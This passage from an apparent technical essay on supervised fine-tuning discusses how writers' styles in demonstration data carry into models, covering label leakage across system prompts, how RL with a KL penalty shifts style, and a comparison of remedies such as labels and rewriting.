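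A developer who has lost track of which source wrote each demonstration can often work it out. Wu and colleagues computed the update that each demonstration would cause in a small model and grouped demonstrations with similar updates. The groups matched the two teacher models with an F1 score of 98.7 percent, where 100 is a perfect match. Human writers would probably be harder to separate, but developers normally know who wrote each demonstration. A label for the form, such as "brief" or "step by step", would be more useful to them than the writer's name.

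### When a labelled style leaks

A style taught under one label can spread to conversations without it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, each to show one of four behaviours under one of 15 system prompts. The behaviours included a verbal tic of mentioning goblins in every answer, and concise reasoning. To measure how narrowly each behaviour stayed with its prompt, they subtracted its average rate under other prompts from its rate under that prompt.

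Behaviour taught under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while behaviour taught under some other prompts did not. The further a prompt moved the model's internal state from its usual one, the narrower the behaviour tended to be (a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B). A label for a special style should therefore be distinctive.

The order of training also matters. When the researchers first taught the goblin habit without a system prompt and then taught it again under specific prompts, narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. A developer who first trains on unlabelled house-style data shouldn't expect a label added later to keep the style confined to labelled prompts.

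### How far later training overrides style

In theory, the effect of RL on style depends on whether the reward favours one. Developers often penalise the model for moving away from its state after SFT. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $r$ the reward, the ideal result is

$$p_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the SFT model uses paragraphs 70 percent of the time and lists 30 percent. If both earn the same reward, the split stays at 70/30. If lists earn 0.2 more reward and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of a list rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the model uses lists 76 percent of the time. But if a house style had reduced lists to 1 percent, the same reward would raise them only to 7 percent. A later stage can therefore make a varied model consistent more easily than it can restore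 a form that SFT has nearly removed. Real training may not shift the model this far, and a weaker penalty would let it move further from its SFT behavior.

Later training can change a model's habits quickly. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) studied a training stage in which a student model writes its own attempts and a teacher model scores the tokens. Within 60 updates, the share of maths problems on which the student tried to use a tool fell from 71.0 to 21.6 percent, although only the first 1,000 token positions received feedback. Accuracy rose from 17.6 to 33.1 percent. Tool use is part of how a model approaches a problem, so this result doesn't show that layout would change as fast.

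Rewards during training can change a model's linguistic form. Zhao, Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 case at OpenAI in which training rewarded metaphors about creatures under a "nerdy" persona, and the chatbot then mentioned goblins in conversations where they didn't belong. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, answers grew longer during RL.

Other effects of SFT persist through RL. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reports that the model's token predictions had much lower entropy during RL when SFT on solutions from outside the model came first than with RL alone. Wu and colleagues found that students with and without mode-conditioning reached the same pass@1 after RL, but the mode-conditioned students still did better when given two or more attempts. They tested this only with a separate model for each mode. For a single model with labels, they expect that RL would need to reward following the label,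 because otherwise the link between label and style could weaken.

None of these experiments gave a house-style model and a free-form model the same preference training and then compared the layouts of their responses. Until someone does, a developer can't count on later training to make the style consistent, especially if the reward comes from a program that checks only the final answer.

### Choosing a remedy

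| Remedy | Extra work | What survives of the writer's choices | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing openings and spelling | Very little | Nearly everything | Little direct testing |
| Rewriting by another model | One new response per demonstration, plus checks by people | Most of the content, and the form only where the rewriter leaves it alone | Small gains on chat, larger ones in maths with longer solutions |
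| Rewriting by the student | The same, with no need for a second model | The same, if the student understands the content | Large gains, mostly from avoiding damage to a finished chat model |
| Labels | One tag per demonstration | Everything | Large gains when labels also marked quality, none in accuracy on graph search |
| Preference training or RL | Little, if the developer plans this stage anyway | Whatever the reward favours | Indirect |

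Labels are the best first choice for most projects because they take almost no effort to add and do not change the text. Light editing can standardise spelling and opening pleasantries. Full rewriting is easier to justify when the student is a finished chat model or the original answers are badly organised.

Rewriting demonstrations also takes little work compared with writing them. For 10,000 demonstrations of 400 tokens each, a model generates about 4 million tokens. A developer can test the rewritten set by training a small student model on it before using it.

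Letting writers answer freely first has an advantage over imposing a checklist from the start. A model could rewrite the answers of writers 4, 5 and 6 in the checklist style in seconds, with some risk of error. It could not tell from three checklist answers which writer would have used a single sentence, or why, because those answers don't record that choice.
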